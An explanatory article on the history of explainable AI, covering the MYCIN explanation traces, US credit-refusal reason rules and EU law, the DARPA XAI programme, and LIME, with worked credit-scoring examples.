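# Explainable AI: its history, the transparency standards it prompted, and whether explanations give people accountability

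## What explanation, transparency and accountability mean

Explainable AI (XAI) is the effort to let people understand why an AI system produced a given output. The name dates from the 2000s, and a large research field developed after 2015. Most of the interest comes from decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit payment, and whom the police treat as a risk. The effort has led to technical standards, rules about what organisations must disclose, and in some places a legal right to an explanation. Much of it is motivated by the hope that people who learn why a system decided against them can tell whether the decision was wrong and get it changed.

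Writers on explainable AI use its main terms loosely. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2025) acknowledge in TS 6254, their joint specification on explainability, that the field suffers from "a certain terminological inconsistency". The differences between explanation, transparency and accountability matter because an organisation can provide one and withhold the others.

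### Accuracy without reasons

Developers build a machine-learned model from past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay. A training program adjusts parameters, the numbers inside the model, until the model's outputs fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The model can then calculate a prediction from facts about a new person (the inputs, or features), and nobody has to write down a reason at any step.

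To test a model's predictions, developers hold back some of the past cases, run the model on them and count the mistakes. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) explains that the error on these cases estimates the error in real use, provided there are enough of them and new cases come from the same population. If a lender's model misjudges 8 of every 100 held-back loans, the lender can expect roughly the same error rate among similar new applicants. This inference uses only the model's track record, so it works equally well for a model that nobody understands. It fails fairly often, either because the population changes or because the model's success depended on an accidental pattern in the old data.

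A model with a sound track record can still be wrong about a particular person. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make this precise. Let y be 1 if an applicant will repay and 0 if not. The lender would like to approve exactly the people with y = 1 but cannot observe y in advance, so it approves applicants when p(x), the probability of repayment given their features x, exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose that τ is 0.7 and that p(x) is 0.6 for some group of applicants. The lender refuses them all, but six in ten would have repaid, so most of the refusals are wrong even though the model's probability is correct.

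In practice, the lender has only the model's estimate of p and the features on file, which may differ from the true ones. A refusal can therefore turn out wrong because of bad luck, a poor estimate or a false entry in the file.

### Three causes of opacity

A system is opaque to people who cannot see how it gets from inputs to outputs. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three causes: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, a lack of technical knowledge among those people, and the complexity and scale of machine-learning methods.

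Even a simple calculation can be opaque if a company keeps it secret. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index during the 2018 California wildfires with an outside company's proprietary model, which the public could not inspect. Kun (2025) recounts in *Can AI be Accountable?* that Houston's school district rated its teachers with software that the district paid for but could not examine. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity, but it does little for readers who lack the technical knowledge to use what the company discloses. They need training or an expert working on their behalf.

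Complexity is harder to remedy. A large neural network may contain millions of parameters, and even builders with full access and the necessary expertise cannot follow the calculation from end to end. They need either a simpler model or a separate method that gives some account of the output.

The phrase "black box" covers both secrecy and complexity, so people arguing about black boxes sometimes misunderstand each other. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses it both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for a proprietary one. ISO/IEC give it two entries, "closed box" for a system that yields only its outputs and "opaque box" for one whose inner workings are not intelligible.

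COMPAS shows why it helps to ask what makes a model opaque. American courts use this proprietary tool in bail and parole decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest equally well. If so, the opacity gives the courts no extra accuracy, while the company keeps a product it can sell. Rudin argues more generally that simple models can be as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, structured facts. In a project on electrical grid failures in New York City, the competing algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The argument is stronger for the kind of data that lenders and courts hold than for images, where Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains.

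### Explainability and transparency

Explainability is the property of an AI system that lets a given audience understand the reasons for its behaviour. ISO/IEC define it in nearly the same words. The audience matters because a system may be explainable to its engineers but not to a person whose application it rejects.

The most direct approach is to use an interpretable model, such as a short points table, that is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. A March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification uses the term "simulatability" for whether people can apply the model's criteria in their heads and arrive at the output. There is no agreed cut-off for how simple a model must be. Rudin thinks that no all-purpose definition of interpretability is possible, but notes that people can handle only about seven things at once, which favours models with few terms.

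For a black-box model, whether complex or secret, the usual substitute is a post hoc explanation. A separate method produces this account of an output afterwards, without changing the model. One common form, feature attribution, gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Another, the counterfactual explanation, states how the inputs would have had to differ for the output to change. Huang and Grote give the example of a lender telling an applicant that they would have got the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher.

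Post hoc explanations vary in faithfulness, the degree to which they match how the model produced its output. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the American data, a second model could imitate its predictions quite well with the rule that black defendants will be re-arrested. That rule would be a false explanation of the first model's predictions, because the first model does not use race.

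The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision process, from a justification, which identifies causes sufficient for the decision whether or not they affected the process. The draft counts either one as an explanation if it is put in terms that humans can understand, so a statement can meet the definition without describing what the system did.

Transparency is broader than explaining single outputs. It means that information is available about a system, its data, its purpose and its use. The ISO/IEC examples include performance, limitations, design choices, data sources and how people labelled the data. The 2025 specification calls for appropriate information to be "communicated" to the relevant people, whereas an earlier ISO/IEC standard called for it to be "made available". An unread report on a website might satisfy the old wording but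 would hardly satisfy the new one.

### Accountability and contestability

Accountability is a relation between parties, so it cannot be built into a model. Many writers on AI use the definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a paper on the government of the European Union. In this definition, an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a professional tribunal. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

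Each part of the definition excludes something that organisations call accountability. Information aimed at the general public does not qualify, because no particular forum receives it and can respond, and neither does an account that the actor feels free to give or withhold. Bovens considers open government an important precondition for accountability, because it may give a forum the information it needs, but it need not involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. The consequences are the most disputed element. Some scholars would accept reporting and debate alone, but Bovens requires at least the possibility of consequences. Bovens uses that word instead of "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but can still secure redress. Kun, applying the scheme to AI, writes more bluntly that "if there is no sanction, then there is no accountability."

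An AI system cannot be the actor because it has no legal personhood, as *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) points out. The actor has to be an organisation or a person, and the candidates are usually the provider, which develops and supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it to make or support decisions. Outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to an outcome, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. With AI, the provider can blame how the deployer used the system, and the deployer can blame the software.

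The person affected by a decision is rarely a forum in this sense. An applicant refused by a bank can ask it questions but can seldom impose consequences on it. That person needs contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. Huang and Grote define contestability more narrowly, as providing enough information to form a basis for demanding that the organisation revoke its decision. Their definition isolates what an explanation could contribute, but it leaves out the official who must read the complaint and the deadline for sending it, either of which can cause a challenge to fail.

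Contestability differs from recourse, which is guidance on how to get a better result next time. A rejected job applicant who hears that one more internship would have led to an interview has recourse. This advice treats the rejection as correct, so it is the applicant who has to change. A person who contests a decision says that the organisation got it wrong and should change the decision. Huang and Grote add that developers and deployers bear the burden of proving that a model is reliable overall, but the affected person has to detect the error in a single decision.

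A system can have one of these properties without another. A bank that scored applicants with a short points table but kept the table secret would have an interpretable model and no transparency. Meta has published the parameters of LLaMA-3.2-11B, one of the language models in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, so anyone can download all eleven billion numbers, but no reader can follow the calculation.

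An outside team's 2020 audit of candidate-screening software from the hiring company pymetrics is an example of accountability without explanations. According to Kun, the auditors examined whether the company correctly applied the four-fifths rule, an American guideline that treats a selection process as suspect if one group's hiring rate falls below 80% of the highest group's. They also checked for misuse of demographic data and for safeguards against manipulation. The company answered their requests and passed, knowing that they would publish any bad findings after 30 days. Rejected candidates did not learn from the audit why they were rejected. Kun presents the case as accountability done well, though he notes that the auditors skipped the debate stage with the company, and publication is a mild consequence.

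People can also contest a decision when the model is kept secret. Clerks make typing errors when they enter the COMPAS answers, and Rudin reports that these errors sometimes determine bail outcomes. At an error rate of 1% per answer, a form with 130 answers has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake. A defendant who can see the completed form and get the court to correct it and recalculate the score can challenge the result effectively without knowing the formula.

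### Who asks for explanations

Different people want different things from an explanation, and the wants do not reduce to one another.

- Developers want to find faults. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists debugging, the choice of input features and better training data among their uses.
- Deployers want to know whether the system can inform their employees' decisions and reduce costs, according to *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). Their staff, who act on the outputs, need to judge how far to trust them.
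- Auditors want documentation rigorous enough to test an organisation's claims about its system.
- Regulators want evidence of compliance with the law. If they mean to require explanations, they also need to know which techniques are feasible, as *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) observes.
- Affected people want to know whether the system discriminates against people like them, and what they can do next. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) names recourse and contesting the decision as their two purposes. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) adds the consumer and worker organisations that act for them.

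The interviews for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* found that the people using explanations of single outputs were overwhelmingly engineers and data scientists, mostly to check models before release. They also found that organisations rarely showed these explanations to the people affected by the decisions. Those people may also ask what the organisation is using the system for, which an analysis of the model can't tell them. *Information That Matters* (2024), which collected questions from affected people without technical training, draws attention to this purpose.

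### A credit model with two inputs

A very small invented model is enough to make most of these ideas concrete. A bank scores loan applicants on two facts. A is 1 if the applicant has held the same job for a long time and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if the applicant has no missed payment on record and 0 otherwise. The formula is

score = 30 + 10A + 20B + 10AB

and the bank approves at 50 or more. Everyone starts with 30 points. A long-held job adds 10 and a clean record adds 20. The last term adds a further 10 only when both are present, because A times B is 0 in every other case. There are four possible applicants.

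| A (long-held job) | B (no missed payment on record) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | Refusal |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | Refusal |
| 0 | 1 | 50 | Approval |
| 1 | 1 | 70 | Approval |

One applicant has not held a job for long and has a missed payment on record, so A = 0 and B = 0. The score is 30, and the bank refuses the loan.

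## Expert systems and credit refusals: explanation before 2015

Rules dating from the 1970s require banks in the United States to give their main reasons when they refuse someone credit. In that decade, researchers at Stanford University were also building a medical program that could show doctors how it reached its advice. The lawmakers and the programmers worked separately and wanted different things from an explanation, but both dealt with calculations that a person could follow on paper.

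### MYCIN and the rule trace

MYCIN, a Stanford program, advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. It was an expert system, a program that applies rules its builders collected from human specialists. For example, under one rule, if an organism is spherical and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), the program concludes with a weight of 0.8 that it is *Neisseria*.

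MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a later account by the project's members, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed, in the programming language LISP, the rule MYCIN was trying. The group then realised that doctors could use the same display if it were in English. The rules were made from only 60 building blocks, so the programmers could write a sentence template for each. Randall Davis turned the command into WHY and added another, HOW. Both rely on a record of every goal MYCIN has pursued, the rules it tried and whether each rule succeeded.

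*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a consultation with MYCIN. When prompted for whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the doctor types WHY. MYCIN displays a message that the answer will help determine the organism's category, followed by Rule 037. The organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen), which satisfies three of the rule's conditions. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule assigns a weight of 0.8 to the conclusion that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

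When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level and explains that it needs the category to identify the organism using Rule 003. HOW moves down instead, showing what a conclusion was based on. If the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, it cites Rule 027, which gave that conclusion a weight of 0.8 and the alternative, that the organism is anaerobic, 0.2. If the doctor asks how it established the stain result, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

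These explanations are almost guaranteed to be faithful, because MYCIN takes them from the same rules and records that produced the advice. They also help doctors find certain errors. A doctor who had entered the wrong stain result would see it at the bottom of the chain, and one who disagreed with Rule 027 would see that the advice relied on it.

The Stanford group later surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a computer consultant. Doctors are responsible for acting on the advice, so they need to be able to judge it. The project's members also listed persuasion among their reasons for wanting explanations. They were writing for doctors and system builders, and their list does not mention patients.

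### What the trace left out

The group discovered the limits of the trace when it tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In a 1983 article, reprinted in edited form as *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, William Clancey discusses a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. The rule exists because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN did not include this reason, so a student could find out that the program was applying the rule but not why the rule existed. The reason also matters in practice, because a doctor who knows that the harm is discoloured teeth can decide that a life-threatening infection justifies the drug.

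As Clancey explains, MYCIN answered WHY only by looking up which rule needed the information and which goal that rule served. Some of the program's behaviour had no medical justification. It tried rules in the order people had entered them, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids simply because the alcoholism rule had a lower number.

When the researchers asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not. A causal explanation also has no natural stopping point, and the one for tetracycline soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey proposed stopping at concepts that the listener already knows. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) described a justification as a rationale written after the fact, which helps people to interpret and improve a rule but does not prove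 it right. The group had previously thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct.

William Swartout found the same gap in a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that calculated doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is too high. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes informal trials in which medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud. One of them asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug, but the program could not have given that answer.

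The digitalis program could only describe its own steps. If a user asked why it needed the blood calcium level, it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. The code set a reduction factor of 0.75 if the calcium level was above 10, but it did not record that high calcium, like digitalis, makes dangerous heart rhythms more likely. Swartout compared the program to a person who can bake a good cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

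Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the dosing program automatically. People first entered medical facts, such as the effects of calcium, and general principles, such as lowering the dose for a patient with a condition that worsens the drug's harmful effects. An automatic programmer combined these into code and recorded each step. When a user asked why the new program needed a calcium reading, XPLAIN could look up the fact and the principle behind that piece of code and give the medical reason. The method reproduced major portions of the digitalis program, but it required someone to write down the relevant medical knowledge first.

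### The name "explainable AI"

Researchers usually credit the name "explainable AI" to *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004). The paper describes Full Spectrum Command, a computer game the US Army used to train infantry captains. The player commands about 120 simulated soldiers. In the review after a mission, the player can click on a soldier and choose from a menu of questions, such as what the platoon's mission is and how many of its members are wounded. The software generates each answer by filling in a sentence template from a log of the mission.

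The paper cites MYCIN and Swartout's later work as models, and its system had the same limitation. It could show a player that clearing a building consists of securing the perimeter and then assaulting the building, but it could not explain why the perimeter comes first, because the programmers had encoded the order of the tasks without the reason for it.

Early versions also explained what smaller units were doing. The developers removed those explanations, partly to keep players focused on platoons and partly because they revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. The developers therefore controlled who saw the fault. Lane, Core and colleagues kept the label for further work at the same institute in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*.

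### Why American lenders must give reasons

The legal tradition grew out of a campaign against discrimination. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned American lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, when many would not lend to married women in their own names. In 1976 Congress extended the Act to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and gave applicants who were refused credit the right to a statement of reasons.

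The Senate committee that handled the 1976 amendments argued that lenders would discriminate less if they knew they had to explain their decisions. It also expected the same brief statement to show applicants where their finances fell short (recourse) and help them correct lenders who had acted on wrong information (contestability).

The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. In 2011 responsibility for them passed to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), whose *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) reissued them without new substantive obligations. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

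The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, though the CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a separate disclosure when a refusal is based on a credit report, as the Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011) notes. Telling applicants only that the lender used a report does not satisfy Regulation B. A lender that refused credit because the report showed unpaid debts has to give that as the reason.

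However, the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. If its scoring system uses the age of the applicant's car, it must name that factor even when the connection with repaying a loan is unclear. The applicant is then much like Clancey's student, who knew which rule the program had applied but not the reason for it. The Act also does not require the lender to reconsider the refusal.

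### Calculating the principal reasons

Many lenders used scorecards, which assign points to each fact about an applicant and add them up. The CFPB commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with an average and naming the factors with the largest shortfalls. The lender may take the average over applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or over all applicants. In this invented example the pass mark is 100 and the applicant scores 78.

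| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 33 | 38 | 5 | 50 | 17 |
| Use of credit limits | 15 | 27 | 12 | 28 | 13 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 18 | 8 | 24 | 14 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 19 | none | 21 | 1 |
| Total | 78 | 102 | | 123 | |

If the applicant is compared with people who only just passed, their biggest weakness is use of credit limits. If they are compared with all applicants, it is payment record. Time in the current job comes second in both cases. A lender that gives two reasons could therefore send either of two letters about the same refusal. Both letters would name factors that lowered the score, and the commentary accepts both methods of comparison.

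Neither letter tells the applicant how to get approved. If the applicant receives the letter based on the near-pass averages and raises both named factors to those averages, the score rises by 20 points to 98, and the lender refuses again.

Lenders and credit bureaus made the procedure routine with reason codes, numbered standard phrases that a computer can print on a letter. A typical reason is that the applicant's card balances are too high compared with their credit limits.

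### The French and European laws

European legislators were more concerned about automated judgements of people. A French law of January 1978 prohibited courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile, and public and private bodies from basing such a decision on a profile alone. It also gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when an organisation used the results against them. The American Act had given applicants a right to the reasons but no matching right to contest them.

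The European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995 required member states to adopt similar rules. Article 15 gave people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. It allowed exceptions, including for some contracts, with safeguards such as a chance for people to give their views. Article 12 gave people a right to know the "logic involved" in automated processing of their data, at least for such decisions. According to the preamble, this right should not harm trade secrets, but companies could not cite secrecy to refuse all information.

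The Directive applied to far more than credit, but a bank could argue that Article 15 did not apply if an employee took a real part in the decision, whereas Regulation B covers refusals by both people and scorecards. The Directive also did not define "logic", and it came with no worked method like the one in the American commentary. Lawyers argued much more about the word's meaning after 2016, when the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to replace the Directive.

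### Why learned models were harder to explain

MYCIN could explain its advice because people had written its rules in medical terms. A neural network that learns to recognise infections from past cases contains no such rules. Its developers could print every multiplication it performs, and this trace would be faithful, but a doctor could not use it because most of the intermediate numbers do not correspond to any medical concept. Swartout had already observed that explanations read from code make sense only if the programmers chose procedures and variables that mean something to the user. XPLAIN does not solve this problem because it needs people to state the facts and principles first, and developers use machine learning largely to avoid doing that.

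The scorecard method fails instead because it assumes that each factor earns its own points regardless of the others. The bank's two-input formula from the earlier example breaks this assumption. Of the 40 points that separate the refused applicant from one with a long-held job and a clean record, 10 are awarded only for having both. The commentary gives no method for dividing those 10 points between the two factors.

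A lender using a model with two inputs could describe their joint effect in the refusal letter. A model with 200 inputs has 19,900 pairs that might interact, as well as larger groups, so a letter listing four reasons may explain little of the result. American regulators issued guidance on such credit models in the 2020s. By then, researchers had proposed several methods for dividing a joint effect among the inputs, and these methods can rank the reasons for the same refusal differently.

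## The DARPA programme and the first widely used explanation methods, 2015 to 2021

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, planned a programme on explainable AI in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. During the same period, other researchers published LIME and SHAP, two feature attribution methods that work on nearly any model. A lender can use either to divide a joint effect among several inputs, which the old scorecard procedure could not do, but the results depend on settings that someone has to choose.

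### Why DARPA funded the research

By 2015, neural networks had greatly improved image recognition. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) cites a 2012 network with a record-low error rate of 16.4% on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. It warns that developers who don't understand how such models work can improve them only by trial and error.

The military expected to rely on these models. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) gives the example of intelligence analysts whose software searches large collections of data and recommends items to investigate. The software often raises false alarms, so the analysts have to judge which recommendations to pursue. Operators of self-driving vehicles and drones have a similar problem, because they need to predict how the machine will behave before sending it on a mission.

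Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for researchers seeking funding, lists six questions that a user should be able to answer: why the system did something, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. The aim was for users to understand the system, trust it appropriately and manage it effectively. The briefing treats error correction as optional, adding "perhaps" to the goal of showing users how to correct mistakes and listing correction as "extra credit" among the measures of success.

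DARPA designed its programme for people who work with an AI system, such as analysts or drone operators. An analyst can ignore a recommendation they doubt. The programme was not designed for people such as borrowers, who have to persuade the bank if they think it was wrong to refuse them.

### The assumed trade-off and the eleven teams

DARPA assumed that the most accurate types of model were also the hardest to explain. A graph in its briefing puts deep learning (neural networks with many layers) highest for accuracy and lowest for explainability, with decision trees near the opposite corner. DARPA labelled the graph "notional" because it showed an expected pattern, not measurements. Rudin's results on re-arrest and electrical grid failures count against the assumption for structured records, but it was more plausible for the images, video and robot control that DARPA wanted to study.

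DARPA looked for ways to improve explainability without losing much accuracy. Researchers could alter neural networks so that they learned features people recognise, develop more accurate versions of models that people can already follow, or treat any model as a black box and fit a simpler one to its behaviour. The agency expected each team to cost between $800,000 and $2 million a year, so eleven teams would cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years.

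Eleven teams started work in May 2017. Some worked on data analysis, some on autonomous systems and some on both.

| Lead institution | Problem area | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Both | Networks made of modules that people can inspect, and extra networks trained to explain others |
| Charles River Analytics | Both | A causal model, learned by adding or removing concepts and recording the effect on the output |
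| University of California, Los Angeles | Both | Graphs of the parts and causes in a scene, explained through dialogue |
| Oregon State University | Autonomy | Game-playing programs with explanations for the people testing them |
| Palo Alto Research Center | Autonomy | A simulated drone, with maps that divide its flight into explainable segments |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Autonomy | Methods that trace a system's behaviour to the most influential training data |
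| SRI International | Data analysis | Answers to questions about images, shown with the visual evidence |
| Raytheon BBN | Data analysis | Networks whose internal units researchers match to concepts such as wheels |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Data analysis | Probabilistic models that users can explore and correct |
| Texas A&M University | Data analysis | Simple models trained to mimic deep networks |
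| Rutgers University | Data analysis | Selected training examples that show how a model classifies |

These approaches varied in how closely the explanation was tied to the calculation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress update (Gunning, 2017), includes a picture of a downy woodpecker with a computer-written explanation that mentions its black and white colouring and the red spot on its crown. Those features are a good reason to call the bird a downy woodpecker, but Gunning and Aha explain that a second network can learn to write such sentences without identifying the features that the original network used. The explanation could then describe the bird correctly without accurately describing how the original network classified it.

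### How user studies measured success

A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. Its members included William Clancey, who had exposed the limits of MYCIN's explanations. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller as the others. The team complained that researchers in the new field often ignored more than 40 years of work on how people use explanations, including work on expert systems.

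The psychologists described a chain of effects that researchers could test at each step. An explanation should first improve the user's mental model, or their idea of how the system works. A better mental model should help the user perform the task and learn when to rely on the system. Researchers could therefore ask users whether they found an explanation clear, test whether they could predict the system's next output, and count their correct decisions. An explanation might do well on the first measure and fail on the others.

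The Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated the programme, planned experiments with four conditions. People would use the new system with full explanations, partial explanations or none, and a control group would use a standard system that could not explain itself. The condition without explanations is important because a team might have changed the model as well as adding explanations, and people might then do better with the new system than with the standard one only because its predictions were more accurate.

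### What the programme had achieved by 2021

In a 2021 retrospective, the programme's managers and evaluator reported that about 12,700 people had taken part in user studies, 1,900 supervised by researchers and 10,800 working on their own, for example through an online labour market. They credited the programme with producing new techniques, stimulating outside research and showing how much careful study design matters. They also collected its software and papers in a public toolkit.

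*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the programme's second manager, summarises the studies. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and were more useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also worsen performance. Oregon State's researchers compared four combinations of explanations for a game-playing program and found that none was clearly best.

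Turek's summary gives no average size for these effects, and higher trust is a success only if the system deserves it. In a study with 22 participants, for example, the Charles River team reported that its explanations increased trust in a pedestrian-detection system. In a study of software that detects a collapsed lung, radiologists saw examples chosen by a Rutgers method. According to Turek, they could predict the software's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. The examples taught them about the software, but this result does not show that their diagnoses improved.

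The retrospective also reports some evidence against the assumed trade-off. Training a system to produce explanations can give it more information to learn from. Turek describes a related Berkeley technique that compares the part of an image a classifier relied on with the evidence it used in training, and corrects some of the classifier's mistakes. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird photographs, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These gains show that an explanation technique can make a neural network more accurate, but not that people could follow the whole network.

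DARPA had originally asked the psychology team for a computational model that would predict how well an explanation would work. The retrospective calls that goal "a bridge too far", and the team produced descriptive models instead. DARPA had also planned to test the teams' systems on the same problems, but decided that it would learn more by letting the teams work on a wide variety. The evaluators therefore scored the design of each user study. The scores helped them judge the quality of the studies but could not show which of the eleven approaches worked best.

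By the end of the programme, its managers had concluded that no explanation method suits everyone. Turek's slides distinguish developers, end users, and policymakers or regulators, who need different levels of detail. The slides do not list the people organisations make decisions about as a separate group.

### Saliency maps for images

A saliency map is a picture that highlights the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed one by measuring how much a very slight change in each pixel would change the score for a class such as "dog". The method is fast because one backward pass through the network gives the result for every pixel. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* describes a slower method, which covers one part of the image at a time and measures how the classification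 changes. Either method can reveal that a classifier depends on the background instead of the animal. But a map that highlights the dog's head doesn't show whether the shape, colour or texture mattered. Researchers later found that some saliency maps fail basic tests of faithfulness to the model.

### LIME: a simple model fitted near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). "Model-agnostic" means that the method can explain any black-box model, because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME assumes that a simple model can approximate a complex one for cases similar to the one being explained, even if it cannot do so for all cases.

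To explain the classification of an email, LIME works as follows.

1. It represents the email as a list of words, each present or absent.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random.
3. It runs the black-box model on every copy and records the outputs.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger if the copy is closer to the original.
5. It selects a small number of words and fits a linear model, which adds a fixed amount to the output for each word present.

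The amounts in the linear model are the explanation. LIME chooses them to minimise the weighted sum of squared errors,

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is an altered copy, f(z) is the black-box output, g(z) is the linear model's output and π(z) is the weight. Ribeiro and colleagues set π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original. The number σ, known as the kernel width, determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

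Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a program that sorted online messages into those about atheism and those about Christianity. The program sorted 94% of held-back messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. On a new collection of websites about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained after people had removed many of the misleading words reached 69.0% on the websites but 88.6% on the original test, so a developer who compared only the original test scores would have chosen the worse model.

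In another experiment, LIME's developers deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training pictures stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so it learned to call an animal a wolf if the background was snowy. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, including two mistakes. At first, 10 people trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible reason for its choices. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

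These results are good news for people who want to find a fault in a model before using it. The participants had several examples to compare, and in the husky experiment the fault was easy to see once an explanation highlighted it. A person refused a loan, by contrast, usually has only their own case and may not know which patterns a credit model should use.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which inputs mattered, and it found over 90% of those inputs. But they acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

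### LIME on the credit example

The bank's formula, score = 30 + 10A + 20B + 10AB, has a non-linear last term. The refused applicant has neither a long-held job (A) nor a clean payment record (B), and the pass mark is 50. A and B have only four possible combinations, so we can use all of them instead of sampling.

The linear model has the form g = c + aA + bB. It has no term for the combination of A and B, so it cannot match all four scores. If all the cases have equal weight, the best fit is

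g = 27.5 + 15A + 25B

The fit divides the 10 joint points equally between the two facts. If each change from the applicant's facts halves the weight, the applicant's own case has weight 1, the two cases with one change have weight 1/2, and the case with two changes has weight 1/4. The best fit is then about

g = 28.9 + 13.3A + 23.3B

| Case | Bank's score | Equal weights | Halved weights |
|---|---|---|---|
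| A = 0, B = 0 (the applicant) | 30 | 27.5 | 28.9 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 40 | 42.5 | 42.2 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 50 | 52.5 | 52.2 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 70 | 67.5 | 65.6 |

The second fit is more accurate for the applicant and less accurate for the most distant case. If distant cases had almost no weight, the coefficients would approach 10 and 20, the points this applicant would gain by changing each fact on its own.

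A difference of this size may not matter much to the applicant, because the payment record ranks first in every version. It could matter if the bank's pass mark were 52 points instead. An applicant who read that a clean payment record was worth 25 points, or even 23.3, would expect it to raise their score of 30 above the pass mark. The actual gain is 20, so the bank would refuse them again.

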